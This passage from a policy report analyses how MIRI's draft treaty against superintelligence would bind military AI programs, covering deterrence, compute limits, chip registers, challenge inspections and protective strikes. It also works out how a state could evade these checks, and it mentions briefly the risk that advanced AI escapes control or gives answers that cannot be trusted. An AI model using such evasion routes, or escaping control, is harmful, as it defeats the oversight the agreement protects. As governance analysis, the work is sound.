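2. One state sees signs that a rival is trying to build superintelligence. It fears that the rival will lose control of the system, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.
3. It threatens to disable the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and finally by physically attacking the data centres.
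4. The rival expects such an attack, and possibly a wider conflict, so it does not make the attempt.

If deterrence works, nobody builds superintelligence, even though nobody has signed a ban. The ministry could finish its training run at the air base, since a model of that size is not an attempt to gain dominance. It could also train larger models until another government decided that it had gone too far.

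*Against racing to AGI*, a July 2025 paper on competition between states, does not count this as a form of racing. It notes that each side would slow the other down instead of speeding itself up, which would avoid the harms of a race. This is an advantage over unrestricted competition, and it doesn't require governments to agree on a treaty text.

### Whether the argument counts against a treaty

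The objection by Hendrycks and colleagues is convincing against a halt that covers only companies, because defence ministries would still fear one another and could take over the companies' work. But a treaty that binds states, unlike a voluntary pause by companies, would cover governments, since they would negotiate it and have to obey it.

Anyone who rejects such a treaty as well must assume that governments would refuse to sign it, or would sign and then cheat without being detected or punished. These assumptions may be true, but some of them fit poorly with deterrence. MAIM requires governments to fear a rival's superintelligence so much that they would risk war to prevent it. A government that frightened has a strong reason to give up its own attempt if its rival does the same. Deterrence also requires a state to detect a dangerous project before it can sabotage it, and similar intelligence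 gathering could reveal a treaty breach.

Deterrence is easier in one respect, because a state relying on it needs to find only the projects that come close to superintelligence. Enforcing a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP requires finding sites as small as the air base, or smaller. The difference is smaller if the treaty's limit is high. To reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a ministry would need about 80,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak, and these would be much harder to hide than 5,000. The argument from verification is therefore stronger against a low threshold than against a high one. As training methods improve, however, a treaty would have to lower its threshold, and a state relying on deterrence would have to look for smaller projects.

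A state can also use sabotage against countries that never joined a treaty, but the effects may not last. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI project might recover faster, because developers regularly save copies of the model's weights during training. The attacker would have to find those copies or keep destroying the computers.

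### The risk of war

According to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because the only remaining threat would be a ballistic attack. Military programs might reach that point first. A ministry can disconnect its computers from the internet, vet everyone who works on them and build the data centre underground. It has good reason to take these precautions anyway, since they also protect the weights from theft. Rivals would then have to choose between bombing the data centre and letting the project continue, and both choices could be disastrous if the country had nuclear weapons.

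Aguirre expected sabotage to begin with training runs or chip factories, but thought it could stop only when all sides had lost the ability either to race or to attack. Each side would believe its survival was at stake, so he thought the result would probably be a catastrophic war. He was describing a race in which the attacks happen, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped the threat of sabotage would prevent both the race and the attacks.

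*Superintelligence Strategy* answered the charge that it advocated attacks on other countries' AI facilities. It compared its work to that of Cold War analysts who studied mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. It argued that states already had the means and the incentives to threaten AI projects, and that MAIM could prevent escalation "if carefully maintained". It contrasted this with calls for one country to use superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly.

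This fairly answers the charge that they wanted attacks. But they also suggested ways to build a stable system of deterrence, so they still have to show that it would be stable. The nuclear comparison is weak on this point. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike before the rival has finished, using incomplete evidence about what the rival is building. If the ministry kept its work secret, other governments might mistake a modest training run for a bid for superintelligence.

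A treaty could reduce that danger by setting a limit in advance. Yudkowsky's 2023 plan also relied on the threat of force, but to uphold a ban on large training runs. The MIRI draft allows "protective actions" for a similar purpose. A ministry that stayed below an agreed threshold could prove it by admitting inspectors. Without a treaty, it would have to guess what its rivals would tolerate, which could change without notice.

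## What the MIRI draft agreement forbids states to do

MIRI has published a draft treaty that sets such a limit in advance and applies it to governments as well as companies. It first appeared in September 2025 on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of the US Congress were among those who asked for specific legislative proposals. MIRI's technical governance team wrote the treaty for a future in which world leaders have recognised the danger. The team called the text a starting point and warned that its drafters were not policy experts and might have made "some foolish mistakes".

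The fuller agreement by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025. Both versions have fifteen articles, many of them almost identical. The main change for states is that the November version gives the United States and China most of the control over how the rules work.

### The duty not to build superintelligence

In both versions, Article I forbids each Party to develop or deploy ASI "by any means", or to seek to do so. Each Party must also prevent anyone else from developing it within its borders and jurisdiction. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce ASI, the article also forbids Parties to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it.

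The ban on a Party's own work covers its defence ministry, since a ministry's acts are the acts of the state. The ban has no territorial limit, because the phrase about borders and jurisdiction applies only to the duty to stop other people. The ministry therefore could not avoid the ban by renting a data centre in an allied country. Because the article forbids deployment as well as development, a government also could not buy a finished superintelligence abroad and use it.

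The drafters modelled the article on the opening of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They gave no state the privilege that treaty gives the five nuclear-weapon states, because they think even one country building ASI would be a catastrophe. Parties must also assist reasonable measures to stop such work in countries outside the agreement, or at least not impede them.

The September version states that each Party "shall not develop" ASI, while the November version states that each Party "does not develop" it. Treaty lawyers usually take "shall" as a sign of a binding duty, and governments that want a non-binding text often avoid the word. A government with a military program might therefore argue that the November article merely describes a policy, though the argument would be weak because the parties still "agree" in Article IV not to train above the limits, and a state that wants to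 leave must give a year's notice. Negotiators could remove the doubt by restoring "shall".

### Why a military purpose is no defence

Article II defines ASI as an AI whose superhuman abilities are enough for it to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition alone would be hard to apply to the air base, because the ministry could say that its model was far below that level, and nobody can reliably test a model that doesn't exist yet.

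Under paragraph 2(a), if a developer breaks the limits in Article IV without authorisation, the other parties must presume that it aims to create ASI. The ministry's run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is five times the main limit, so the presumption would apply even if the model was meant only to plan fuel deliveries. The paragraph gives the ministry no way to rebut the presumption, such as letting outsiders examine the model.

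The presumption is harsh, because a model of that size is not a serious attempt at superintelligence. Without it, however, the other parties would have to prove what the ministry intended, and most of the evidence would be classified. The presumption also has consequences beyond the breach, since an attempt to build ASI entitles other states to take protective actions under Article XII.

The other definitions also leave little room for a military exemption. A training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whoever carries it out and for whatever reason. The parties count its operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, then use the higher total, so a ministry can't lower the count by changing the number format. The definition of AI covers systems that plan, learn or act in "physical, social or cyber domains", which would include a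 drone's autopilot or a tool for breaking into networks. The drafters admit that this may be too broad and would like to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition, which armies also use, from the definition.

The definitions are less clear about training runs that are split up. Aguirre's caps count all the computation that went into a model, but the MIRI draft has no equally explicit rule for successive runs on the same weights. Treating a planned series of runs as a single "computational process" would be the sensible reading, but a ministry that wanted to train a model in stages would dispute it.

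### Two governments in charge

Article III of MIRI's September text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets up an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would meet in a conference with one vote each, and a smaller Executive Council would oversee the agency's staff. The November version drops the conference. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB), headed by a Director-General, would do the daily work under an Executive Council that would start with only two members.

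| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Usually by majority | By consensus, and each member can veto the CTB's decisions |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The agency reviews it, and 30 days without a reply counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
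| Exceptions above the limits | Two-thirds vote of the council | The CTB may allow them unless a council member vetoes |
| Amendments | Any party can block them | The council adopts them by consensus |

Under the September rules, the other council members could outvote the United States or China, even on a matter that affected its own armed forces, but the November rules prevent this. The drafters argue that no agreement would work without both countries, and that each would insist on verifying the other's compliance itself. That is probably right, and the change may make both more likely to sign. Both countries also accept the same ban as everyone else.

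The amendment rule is harder to defend. Washington and Beijing could agree to exempt their own armed forces from Article IV, with immediate effect. The other parties would receive the proposal and an explanation but have no vote. The drafters see this consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. It would work well while the two governments distrusted each other, but it would not prevent a deal between them. Under the September rule, any party could have blocked that deal, though a single small state could also have blocked an amendment that everyone else thought urgent.

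France, Russia and the United Kingdom would lose the guaranteed seats they had in the September version. Each would have to give up its own large training runs under rules that two other nuclear powers could rewrite. The November version leaves the council's membership open to negotiation, and these countries would presumably ask for seats. But each new member would add another veto, and its defence ministry would have an interest in how the government used that veto.

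The Director-General can also change the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and needs the council's approval to continue. A training run that a ministry had lawfully planned could therefore become illegal overnight. A government on the council could use its veto to restore the old limit, but any other government would have to persuade both the United States and China.

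The two versions published in 2026 do not appear to add duties for states. MIRI's *Summary*, from May, describes itself as informal and very abbreviated. It restates the November rules and adds that the council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China, so other governments may never join it. The version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July has the same abstract as the 2025 report, including the coalition and the restrictions on training and research.

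### The limits on training

Article IV sets numerical limits for the general ban. Each Party agrees not to conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP or allow any entity in its jurisdiction to do so. The limit for post-training, or further training of an existing model, is 10^23 FLOP. Within these limits, runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. MIRI had used the same figures in September.

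The ministry's 5,000 chips would reach the approval level in 83 minutes. The full run at the air base would be illegal regardless of the inspectors' views.

The drafters set the main limit on training computation slightly below what leading developers were using in August 2025. For comparison, they cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also wanted a margin for better methods, since the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year.

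The post-training limit deals mainly with models that exist when the agreement takes effect. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models already had public weights, so the drafters thought it impractical to stop people from using them but practical to prevent large modifications.

A defence ministry has a good reason to finish its biggest training run before the agreement takes effect, because it could then keep using the model and adapt it within the post-training limit. A ministry that had waited could train nothing comparable, and this disadvantage might last as long as the halt did. The cut-off date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar incentive. The problem could be worse here because the drafters expect governments to move towards the agreement in stages, which would give ministries plenty of warning.

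Article IV also requires a Party that finds an illegal run to stop it and report it to the CTB, and the run may resume only with the CTB's approval. If a civilian regulator discovered what was happening at the air base, its government would have to report its own defence ministry to a body that answers to Washington and Beijing. Many governments would be tempted to close the project quietly instead, but concealing it would be a second breach. A government could not simply blame disobedient officers, as it might under the 2023 draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil.

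### Inspectors and classified work

A smaller military training run could still be legal. If a defense ministry wanted to train a model on intercepted messages using 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the run would be well below the main limit but would need approval, because it would be five times the approval threshold.

Before starting a training run, a ministry would have to send the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. CTB staff could examine the data under supervision. The draft agreement expects some of the data to be classified and provides safeguards, including access logs, protection against copying and the option of reviewing everything at the training site. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. But if the ministry withholds data the staff need to see, the CTB can refuse the run.

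An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then give written approval. They check that the code uses only methods on a list of approved techniques, so a ministry would have to reveal a secret training method to get it on the list. Either inspector may refuse or demand changes, and the article does not limit the grounds for doing so. The Pentagon would need a Chinese official's approval for each such run, and the People's Liberation Army would need an American official's. France's defence ministry would need both, but France would have no inspector at American or Chinese sites.

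MIRI's September version had the agency keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. The November version has the CTB share this information with the United States and China. Someone who reads intelligence reports under supervision can remember them without keeping a copy, and the training data alone could show which messages a country had intercepted. Most defence ministries would probably give up the run rather than agree to this.

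The CTB could also ask for copies of the model during and after training, and pause the run if the model behaved worryingly. Article XIII lets CTB officials test finished models. Other governments would not normally get access to a model they had not trained, but the Director-General could publish detailed results if this seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A military owner might reasonably fear that publication would reveal what its system could do.

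The ministry could avoid much of this by taking an existing model and training it further on classified material. If the run used less than 10^22 FLOP, no inspector would need to approve it. For a model with 100 billion weights, the rule of thumb from the first section allows about 16 billion tokens of text, more than 100,000 books. The ministry could also leave the weights alone and put secret documents in the model's instructions, which doesn't count as training. The approval rule would end most large classified training runs but leave armies free to adapt existing AI to a good deal of secret work.

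### Exceptions for activities "deemed safe"

Paragraph 4 of Article IV contains the clearest exception for work above the limits. It lets the CTB authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others "deemed safe by the Director-General". These exceptions can include training runs larger than 10^24 FLOP under the CTB's oversight. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an exception can create a presumption of approval.

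The list includes no military activity, but the words "such as" leave it open, and nothing in the paragraph excludes military activities. Whether one qualifies depends largely on what "safe" means. In an agreement against superintelligence, the word most naturally means that an activity could not lead to ASI or help someone build it. A missile guidance system might meet that standard even though its purpose is to kill people, and so might a model that predicts when aircraft engines will fail.

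The veto would often prevent abuse. The United States could block a Chinese military project that it thought gave China an advantage, and China could do the same to an American one. The danger is that each government would allow the other a project because it wants one of its own. A third country could neither join this bargain nor stop it. In September, MIRI had required ten of the fifteen council members to vote for an exception, which would have made a private deal between two governments much harder.

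In its summary, MIRI describes these exceptions as "specialized training runs" and gives narrow safety and medical purposes as examples, which makes them seem somewhat more limited. But the summary doesn't restrict what the clause itself permits. If the drafters want to exclude military work, they could add a sentence saying so. A ministry might still seek approval under a civilian label, but the CTB would have a clear ground for refusing.

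### Research that remains free

Article VIII also restricts research, because better methods could let developers build more capable models without exceeding the training limits. The restrictions cover methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the computation needed to build it, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and advances in AI chips. A division of the CTB classifies each restricted topic as "Controlled", meaning that research can continue under monitoring, or "Banned".

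Article VIII would bar a state from conducting banned research itself and from funding, procuring, hosting or teaching it, so a ministry could not commission the work from a university or from a company abroad. The drafters' historical examples are weaker, because they restrained private people while the government went on with its own weapons research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had produced it. A 1951 law lets American agencies order inventors to keep a patent application secret.

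The November version adds a clause that expressly permits research on specific applications, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities towards ASI. Its examples include drug discovery, climate modelling, industrial automation and robotics for specific tasks. A ministry could plausibly claim the same freedom for a drone that recognises tanks, since that is also a robot with a specific task. The September text had no such clause, and it restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, as well as any improvement in the methods behind the most advanced models that would make AI more capable or efficient.

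For armed forces, the November version is looser on research and stricter on medium-sized training runs. The looser research rule permits more harmless work, and a ministry is more likely to obey a ban that leaves its ordinary projects alone. But officials must judge whether a project is about one application or about general ability, and a battlefield planning system could be both. The training limits also still apply to permitted research, so a ministry that designs a better targeting system needs approval to train it above 10^22 FLOP.

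### An exempt project, now or later

The agreement does not create a sanctioned project at the outset. The exceptions in Article IV apply to kinds of activity and give no organisation a standing right to do what others may not. The CTB sets limits and reviews models, but it is not a laboratory like the one in the MAGIC plan. By this report's definitions, the agreement covers state programs outright, including those of the United States and China.

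The agreement has unlimited duration, but the accompanying report discusses when governments might lift the restrictions. Its conditions, which the drafters leave open to debate, include several years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on ASI. They also include strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". World leaders might add other conditions, such as progress on unemployment or the concentration of power.

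If only that project could train above the limits, it would in effect be a sanctioned project. If governments lifted the limits for everyone once it existed, it would not be a sanctioned project, but a cautious project would then have competitors with less reason for caution. The draft does not say which arrangement would apply. Its term "globally-monitored" is also weaker than "globally governed". A Pentagon-run laboratory with foreign inspectors on site could meet that condition, though China would probably want at least a share in running it. Under the amendment rule, the Executive Council would decide, which perhaps means the United States and China alone.

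The drafters' reasons for the halt explain why they would not start with such a project. Like Yudkowsky in 2023, they think it hardly matters who owns the laboratory. They also doubt that a careful developer would know when to stop, since there is no reliable way to predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities. If the developer stopped too late, governments would have to control the model's use as well as its training, which is much harder.

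The strongest argument for an exempt project is that it could use early AGI systems to work out how to control more powerful ones, and so shorten the halt. The drafters concede that this might work if developers had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than the AI field is today. But they warn that a weak system may not be able to solve the problem, and a strong one may already be dangerous. The project's staff would also need good grounds to trust the system's answers, which is part of what they are trying to learn. The drafters call this an irresponsible gamble, which is fair for a project that begins now but becomes less convincing as alignment research improves. The conditions for ending the halt allow for such improvement.

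The drafters acknowledge several drawbacks to refusing an exemption. The halt might last for decades. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and expect some harm to legitimate AI work. Governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers to control their own citizens, although the drafters think an uncontrolled race would carry a greater risk of tyranny. They would also let existing chips keep running so that people could still use today's AI, even though a state that broke the agreement could then move quickly.

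Scher and colleagues believe that the plan would be technically sufficient to hold off ASI if governments adopted it today, but that better AI or new methods of development could weaken it. They also accept that the political will is missing. Even with that will, a government that had joined the agreement might support a secret project. Other leaders who suspected this would have to choose between keeping the halt, at the risk of losing to that project, and abandoning the halt to build ASI themselves.

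## How the MIRI draft would inspect and stop military projects

A defence ministry that meant to break the agreement would need chips, skilled staff and a site hidden from the other parties. The MIRI draft would track chips and researchers, and it gives members several ways to find such a site and, as a last resort, destroy it. These rules apply to armed forces as well as companies, but the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own bases.

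### A register of chips

Article V of the MIRI draft requires each Party to keep every cluster of AI chips in its jurisdiction above 16 H100-equivalents at a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the threshold. The article has no exemption for armed forces or intelligence services, so a cluster of 5,000 such chips at an air base would also have to be at a declared facility.

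The ministry's government would have 120 days to register the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and would have to update the entry at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB certifies their destruction, so the ministry couldn't report a thousand chips as broken and rebuild the cluster elsewhere. Linked chips count as a single cluster, so it also couldn't spread 2,000 chips across buildings, 16 to a building, and link them to train one model.

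Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the main training limit of 10^24 FLOP. They would consider a lower figure, but small clusters are hard to find. They expect a site with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult.

Military leaders would notice that the register could also serve as a list of targets. The draft would concentrate chips in a few known places partly so that other states can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. Armed forces accepted something similar under the 1991 START treaty, when the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons.

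The phrase "within their jurisdiction" leaves a gap for chips at overseas bases, because two allied governments might each claim that the other had to declare them.

### Lighter checks at sensitive sites

Declared chips may keep running, so inspectors also need to know what those chips are computing. Article VII provides for continuous checks, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

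Paragraph 5 allows less intrusive methods at sites that are sensitive for national security. Foreign inspectors may get less physical access and face stricter security when they enter, and automated monitoring may replace some of their work. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but still insist on proof that nobody is using such a site for dangerous AI work. If the CTB can't get enough assurance, paragraph 3 requires the owner to switch the chips off and let the CTB verify that they stay off.

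One hard case is El Capitan, a supercomputer that the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons. The draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", so China would be entitled to proof that El Capitan was not training AI. The Americans would not let a Chinese inspector read its data. Three of the methods in Article VII would work very differently there:

- **Repeating jobs.** The operator declares what the computer has run, and inspectors repeat a sample elsewhere to see whether the results match. For a weapons laboratory this is probably unacceptable, because the inspectors would need the secret job itself.
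- **Slower connections.** During training, groups of chips process different data and share their changes to the weights after every step, as Aaron Scher explained in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Limiting the capacity of the cables between groups makes this very inefficient but barely affects the use of a finished model. Inspectors can check cables without seeing any data. However, large physical simulations also need fast connections, so the limit would cripple El Capitan's legitimate work.
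- **Limits on number formats.** Weapons simulations rely heavily on 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Blocking the shorter formats would slow training severely and leave much of the simulation work alone, but it would probably require secure controls inside the chips.

The automated methods that would keep foreigners out of military sites are not ready. Scher and colleagues think that chip owners could probably bypass remote monitoring today, and they expect secure on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years. Until then, they see a choice between permanent on-site monitoring and switching the chips off. Military sites therefore gain little from paragraph 5 at first, because a capable state could defeat the automated methods. MIRI's researchers are still working on the problem, and MIRI lists projects from 2026 on connection limits and on monitoring that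 protects private data.

The United States and China can also each veto the CTB's decisions, presumably including a decision that a military computer must be switched off.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They would keep each check narrow, require inspectors to pass on only what is relevant, and require the CTB to protect state secrets. This should reassure a ministry about leaks to the public or to most other governments. It does not keep information from the United States and China, because Article X requires the CTB to give both of them everything it receives, unfiltered.

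### Finding an undeclared site

A government that wanted a secret project could sabotage its own register, so Scher and colleagues rely on other governments to look for what is missing. Under Article X, parties are expected to use their national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception. They must not interfere with one another's surveillance or deliberately hide things from it. A ministry that moved its cluster into a tunnel to hide it from satellites would break this rule even if it never trained a model there.

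Chip sales leave records, and the drafters expect that even classified programs bought most of their chips from suppliers that investigators can trace. But there is also a large black market. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, where a military program could buy some of them. Newly made chips would be harder to divert because, under Article VI, the CTB would coordinate monitoring of them from the factory until installation.

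Skilled researchers are scarcer than chips. The MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who previously did research the agreement restricts, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If a hundred of these people stopped publishing and took secret jobs, other governments would probably notice. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals.

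The draft does not exempt military laboratories from these checks, but it lists the checks only as methods that "could" be used. A small project might also escape them, since a new approach to AI could need just a few researchers and ordinary computers. In his talk, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's big question marks.

Whistleblowers matter most at military sites, where rival governments find it hard to gather intelligence. Article X protects public officials and contractors as well as company staff. It voids their non-disclosure agreements, bars their governments from prosecuting them, and requires parties to offer asylum to them and their families. If an officer at the air base told the CTB about undeclared chips, her government would breach Article X by punishing her, even though the secrecy laws of most countries forbid such disclosures.

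A government that was hiding a cluster might punish a whistleblower even if it had promised to protect her. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs he had taken there to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him from Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Asylum offers more protection than a promise from the government she has exposed, though an American officer might hesitate to seek it in China. Scher and colleagues also considered rewards for informants but noted that other governments might see them as payments to defect.

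### Who can order an inspection

If a satellite image or an informant points to a site, any Party may request a challenge inspection. Article X sets four main conditions:

- The Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus.
- The country where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.
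- The inspected Party and the Party that made the request must both approve the inspectors. The CTB helps them keep lists of approved people.
- A Party's territory may have at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the number.

The council starts with the United States and China as its only members, so either could block an inspection of its own site or an ally's by withholding consent. France or India could not block an inspection unless it gained a seat.

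The drafters modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's approval rule is nearly the reverse of the draft's. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a stronger legal right to inspect would not guarantee that anyone used it.

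The veto is defensible because neither country is likely to sign an agreement that lets its main rival into any base it chooses. A refusal would also arouse suspicion, and if the United States blocked one Chinese request, it could expect China to block the next American one. But refusals are hard to interpret, because a country might hide an air base from inspectors to protect a new bomber rather than to conceal a computer. The rival would learn little from the refusal and would probably be more afraid.

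A limited right to inspect without permission would be a middle course. The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, initially gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year that the other could not veto. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from April 2026, describes something closer to this, in which the United States and China could carry out random inspections or visit particular sites on suspicion. Article X does not provide for random challenge inspections or let either country act without the other's consent.

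Two smaller gaps would also help a ministry evade inspection. First, the duty to open a site falls on the country where it is located, so inspecting an American base in Germany would depend on Germany, which might not have the right to open it. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers this case by including places under a state's jurisdiction or control. Second, 20 inspections a year is not many for a country with hundreds of military sites, especially if its government creates false alarms at some of them.

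### A hidden cluster of 2,000 chips

Suppose the ministry keeps 2,000 H100s off the register. By MIRI's figures, 16 of these chips need about two years, or 731 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. More chips shorten the time in proportion:

731 days × 16 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 5.8 days

Article XI gives a Party 36 hours to acknowledge a query about a possible breach and 5 days to explain itself. If a rival sent its query as the run began, the ministry's government could wait the full 5 days before answering. By then the run would be about 86 per cent of the way to the limit, which it would pass some 20 hours later. Even if the council ordered an inspection as soon as the answer arrived, the ministry could keep inspectors out for another 24 hours.

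A rival could skip the query and request a challenge inspection at once. If the council agreed the same day, inspectors could be inside when only about a sixth of the computation was done. The calculation also assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed using eight-bit numbers. At the slower speed assumed so far for the air base, the run would take about two weeks, leaving time for both a query and an inspection.

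The bigger omission is the preparation before the run, any part of which could reveal the project. The 2,000 H100s would cost more than $60 million at MIRI's 2025 price, and the ministry would probably need months to install cooling, recruit engineers and run tests. The chips alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 2,000 American homes, though this might not stand out at a large base. For a cluster of 1,000 chips, Scher and colleagues rate supply records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign investigators, but satellites as only somewhat useful. They do not count on electricity monitoring at that size.

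The example shows that the query procedure is too slow to stop a run already under way. It gives little indication of how soon the ministry could build ASI, because the drafters set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, and the same 2,000 chips would take about 16 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

A larger secret project would be more dangerous. A member of MIRI's team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. They would probably be scattered among many owners, but a ministry that gathered 500,000 could reach 10^27 FLOP in just over three weeks. A site of that size would be much harder to hide because it needs as much power as a city.

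Scher and colleagues admit that covert state projects inside the coalition could defeat the agreement, and that they can't predict how well its safeguards would work. In his talk, Scher worried that the United States and China might both divert some chips and a few top scientists before monitoring began. A long negotiation would make this easier, since governments with a year's notice of inspections could use that time to set up a secret facility.

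### Force without permission

Article XII permits a Party to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware, and they may target members of the agreement or outsiders. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the Party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans, or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

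The article also requires an attacker to minimise harm to civilians where practical, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has gone. The attacker may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. In return, the other parties agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate against it.

A Party can attack without the council's approval. The council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

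| Step against a suspected military site | Who decides | Could the United States or China block it at its own site? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and signals surveillance | Each Party | No, and interference is forbidden |
| Request for an explanation | Any Party | No, but it has 5 days to answer |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council | Yes |
| Finding that a Party broke the agreement | Executive Council | Yes |
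| Protective action | Any Party | No |

This combination is dangerous. If the Pentagon hid a cluster and Washington vetoed an inspection, China could not send inspectors or obtain a formal finding, but it could still claim a right to sabotage or bomb the site. Negotiators could reduce the risk by allowing a strike on a member only after it has refused an inspection, with an exception for emergencies.

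One objection to Article XII is that it could start a war, but MIRI says the agreement is meant to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments alternatives, such as verification and a way to settle disputes. MIRI also argues that states would act against an ASI project whatever a treaty said, so it is better to state the conditions openly. It cites Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as precedents.

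The MIRI draft is probably right that clear limits are better than guesswork, but its precedents involve attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. A government is unlikely to bomb an American or Chinese base over 2,000 chips, and the proportionality requirement should rule it out. A country under attack would also find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate. Sanctions and sabotage seem much more plausible than air strikes against the two strongest members.

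A Party considering an attack would also judge its own evidence. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction, and investigators later found no stockpiles. The presumption in Article II makes a similar mistake more likely, because the attacker does not have to show what an illegal training run was for.

The legal basis is weaker for strikes on countries outside the agreement. The drafters invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. These countries have also not agreed to forgo retaliation. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak, the precedent Yudkowsky cited.

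### Unequal members

Paragraph 5 of Article VII allows different checks at different sites, and Scher and colleagues warn that this could damage the agreement if governments see it as unfair. They reply that armed forces would be more willing to accept less invasive monitoring, and that every site must still provide proof. That is a sensible bargain as long as all armed forces get similar terms. However, the commentary has the Executive Council's members work out the details with the owners of sensitive sites. France's intelligence service would therefore negotiate its terms with American and Chinese officials, while the United States and China would each need only the other's agreement.

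The same inequality affects inspections and the sharing of information. Scher and colleagues defend it as reflecting actual power. They expect other countries to join because members could keep and buy chips that outsiders could not. Council members would also pay for the regular budget. Small countries with no plans for advanced military AI might accept these terms, but the choice would be harder for France, Russia, India or the United Kingdom, whose armed forces would have to open their sites to inspection under rules that others could block.

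### Leaving the agreement

Article XV allows withdrawal on the same grounds as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must remove all covered clusters and equipment for making advanced chips from its territory or make them permanently unusable. The air base would lose its 5,000 chips even if the ministry had used them only to run old models.

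The drafters admit that the MIRI draft's withdrawal terms go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. The terms are meant to prevent a state from building up its chips as a member and then leaving to start a race. A state that withdrew would still be open to protective actions if it tried to build ASI.

A state that intends to build ASI is unlikely to hand over its chips first. The drafters point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger safeguards that negotiators could add, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Another option is to put important clusters in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. Both would make the agreement harder to break but harder for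 a defence ministry to accept, since it could lose its computers in a crisis that had nothing to do with AI.

### The agreement as a military coalition

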